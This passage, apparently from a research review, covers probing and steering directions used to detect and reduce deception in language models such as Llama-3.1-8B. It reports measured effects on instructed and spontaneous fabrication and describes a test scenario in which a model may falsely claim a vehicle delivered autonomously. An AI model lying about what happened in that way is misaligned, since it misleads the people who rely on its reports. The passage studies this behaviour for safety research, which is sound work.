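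That is still modest evidence for a threshold, because the scores are averages of a judge's ratings and there are only three strengths above zero. The last three rows show no slow start, so any flat region there ends before strength 0.5.

Luikham also found that the best token position for detecting deception differs from the best one for extracting steering directions. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could barely predict whether the model would deceive spontaneously, with 53% balanced accuracy. Yet directions taken from that position generally steered better than those taken from the reply. A direction can therefore steer the model even when a probe at the same position detects almost no usable signal, although a better probe might have detected more.

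Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. They steered the model while it read an honest transcript and asked it whether the assistant had been deceptive. They also steered it while it wrote its own replies, which another model rated for deception. On a role-playing test, their strongest direction at strength +2 shifted the model's answers about the transcript by 0.35, where 1 is the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The deception ratings for its own replies hardly changed, moving by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale.

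The first measure also rose by 0.12 at strength −2, whereas it would have fallen if the response were linear. Replies at both extremes were fairly incoherent, so some of this rise may come from damage to the model. An attribution score based on the yes-or-no question could be accurate for that question and still be a poor measure of whether the model lies.

The evidence is weaker for spontaneous deception than for refusal at almost every step. In Luikham's scenarios, the model rarely fabricated without an instruction (its average score was 6.2), so there was little to suppress. When it did fabricate, steering with the instructed direction made 97% of the replies honest. Random directions also made 35% honest on average, so many of these lies were probably borderline.

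None of these studies compares first-order estimates with exact effects on lying. Refusal is easier to study because it tends to begin with a few recognisable tokens, while a lie can begin with any word, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Yes-or-no questions partly avoid this problem. In one of Luikham's prompts, a delivery vehicle needed remote help, and the model is asked whether the vehicle completed the delivery autonomously. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" would give a continuous score for that lie, and researchers could use it to compare gradients with exact patches on the same prompt.
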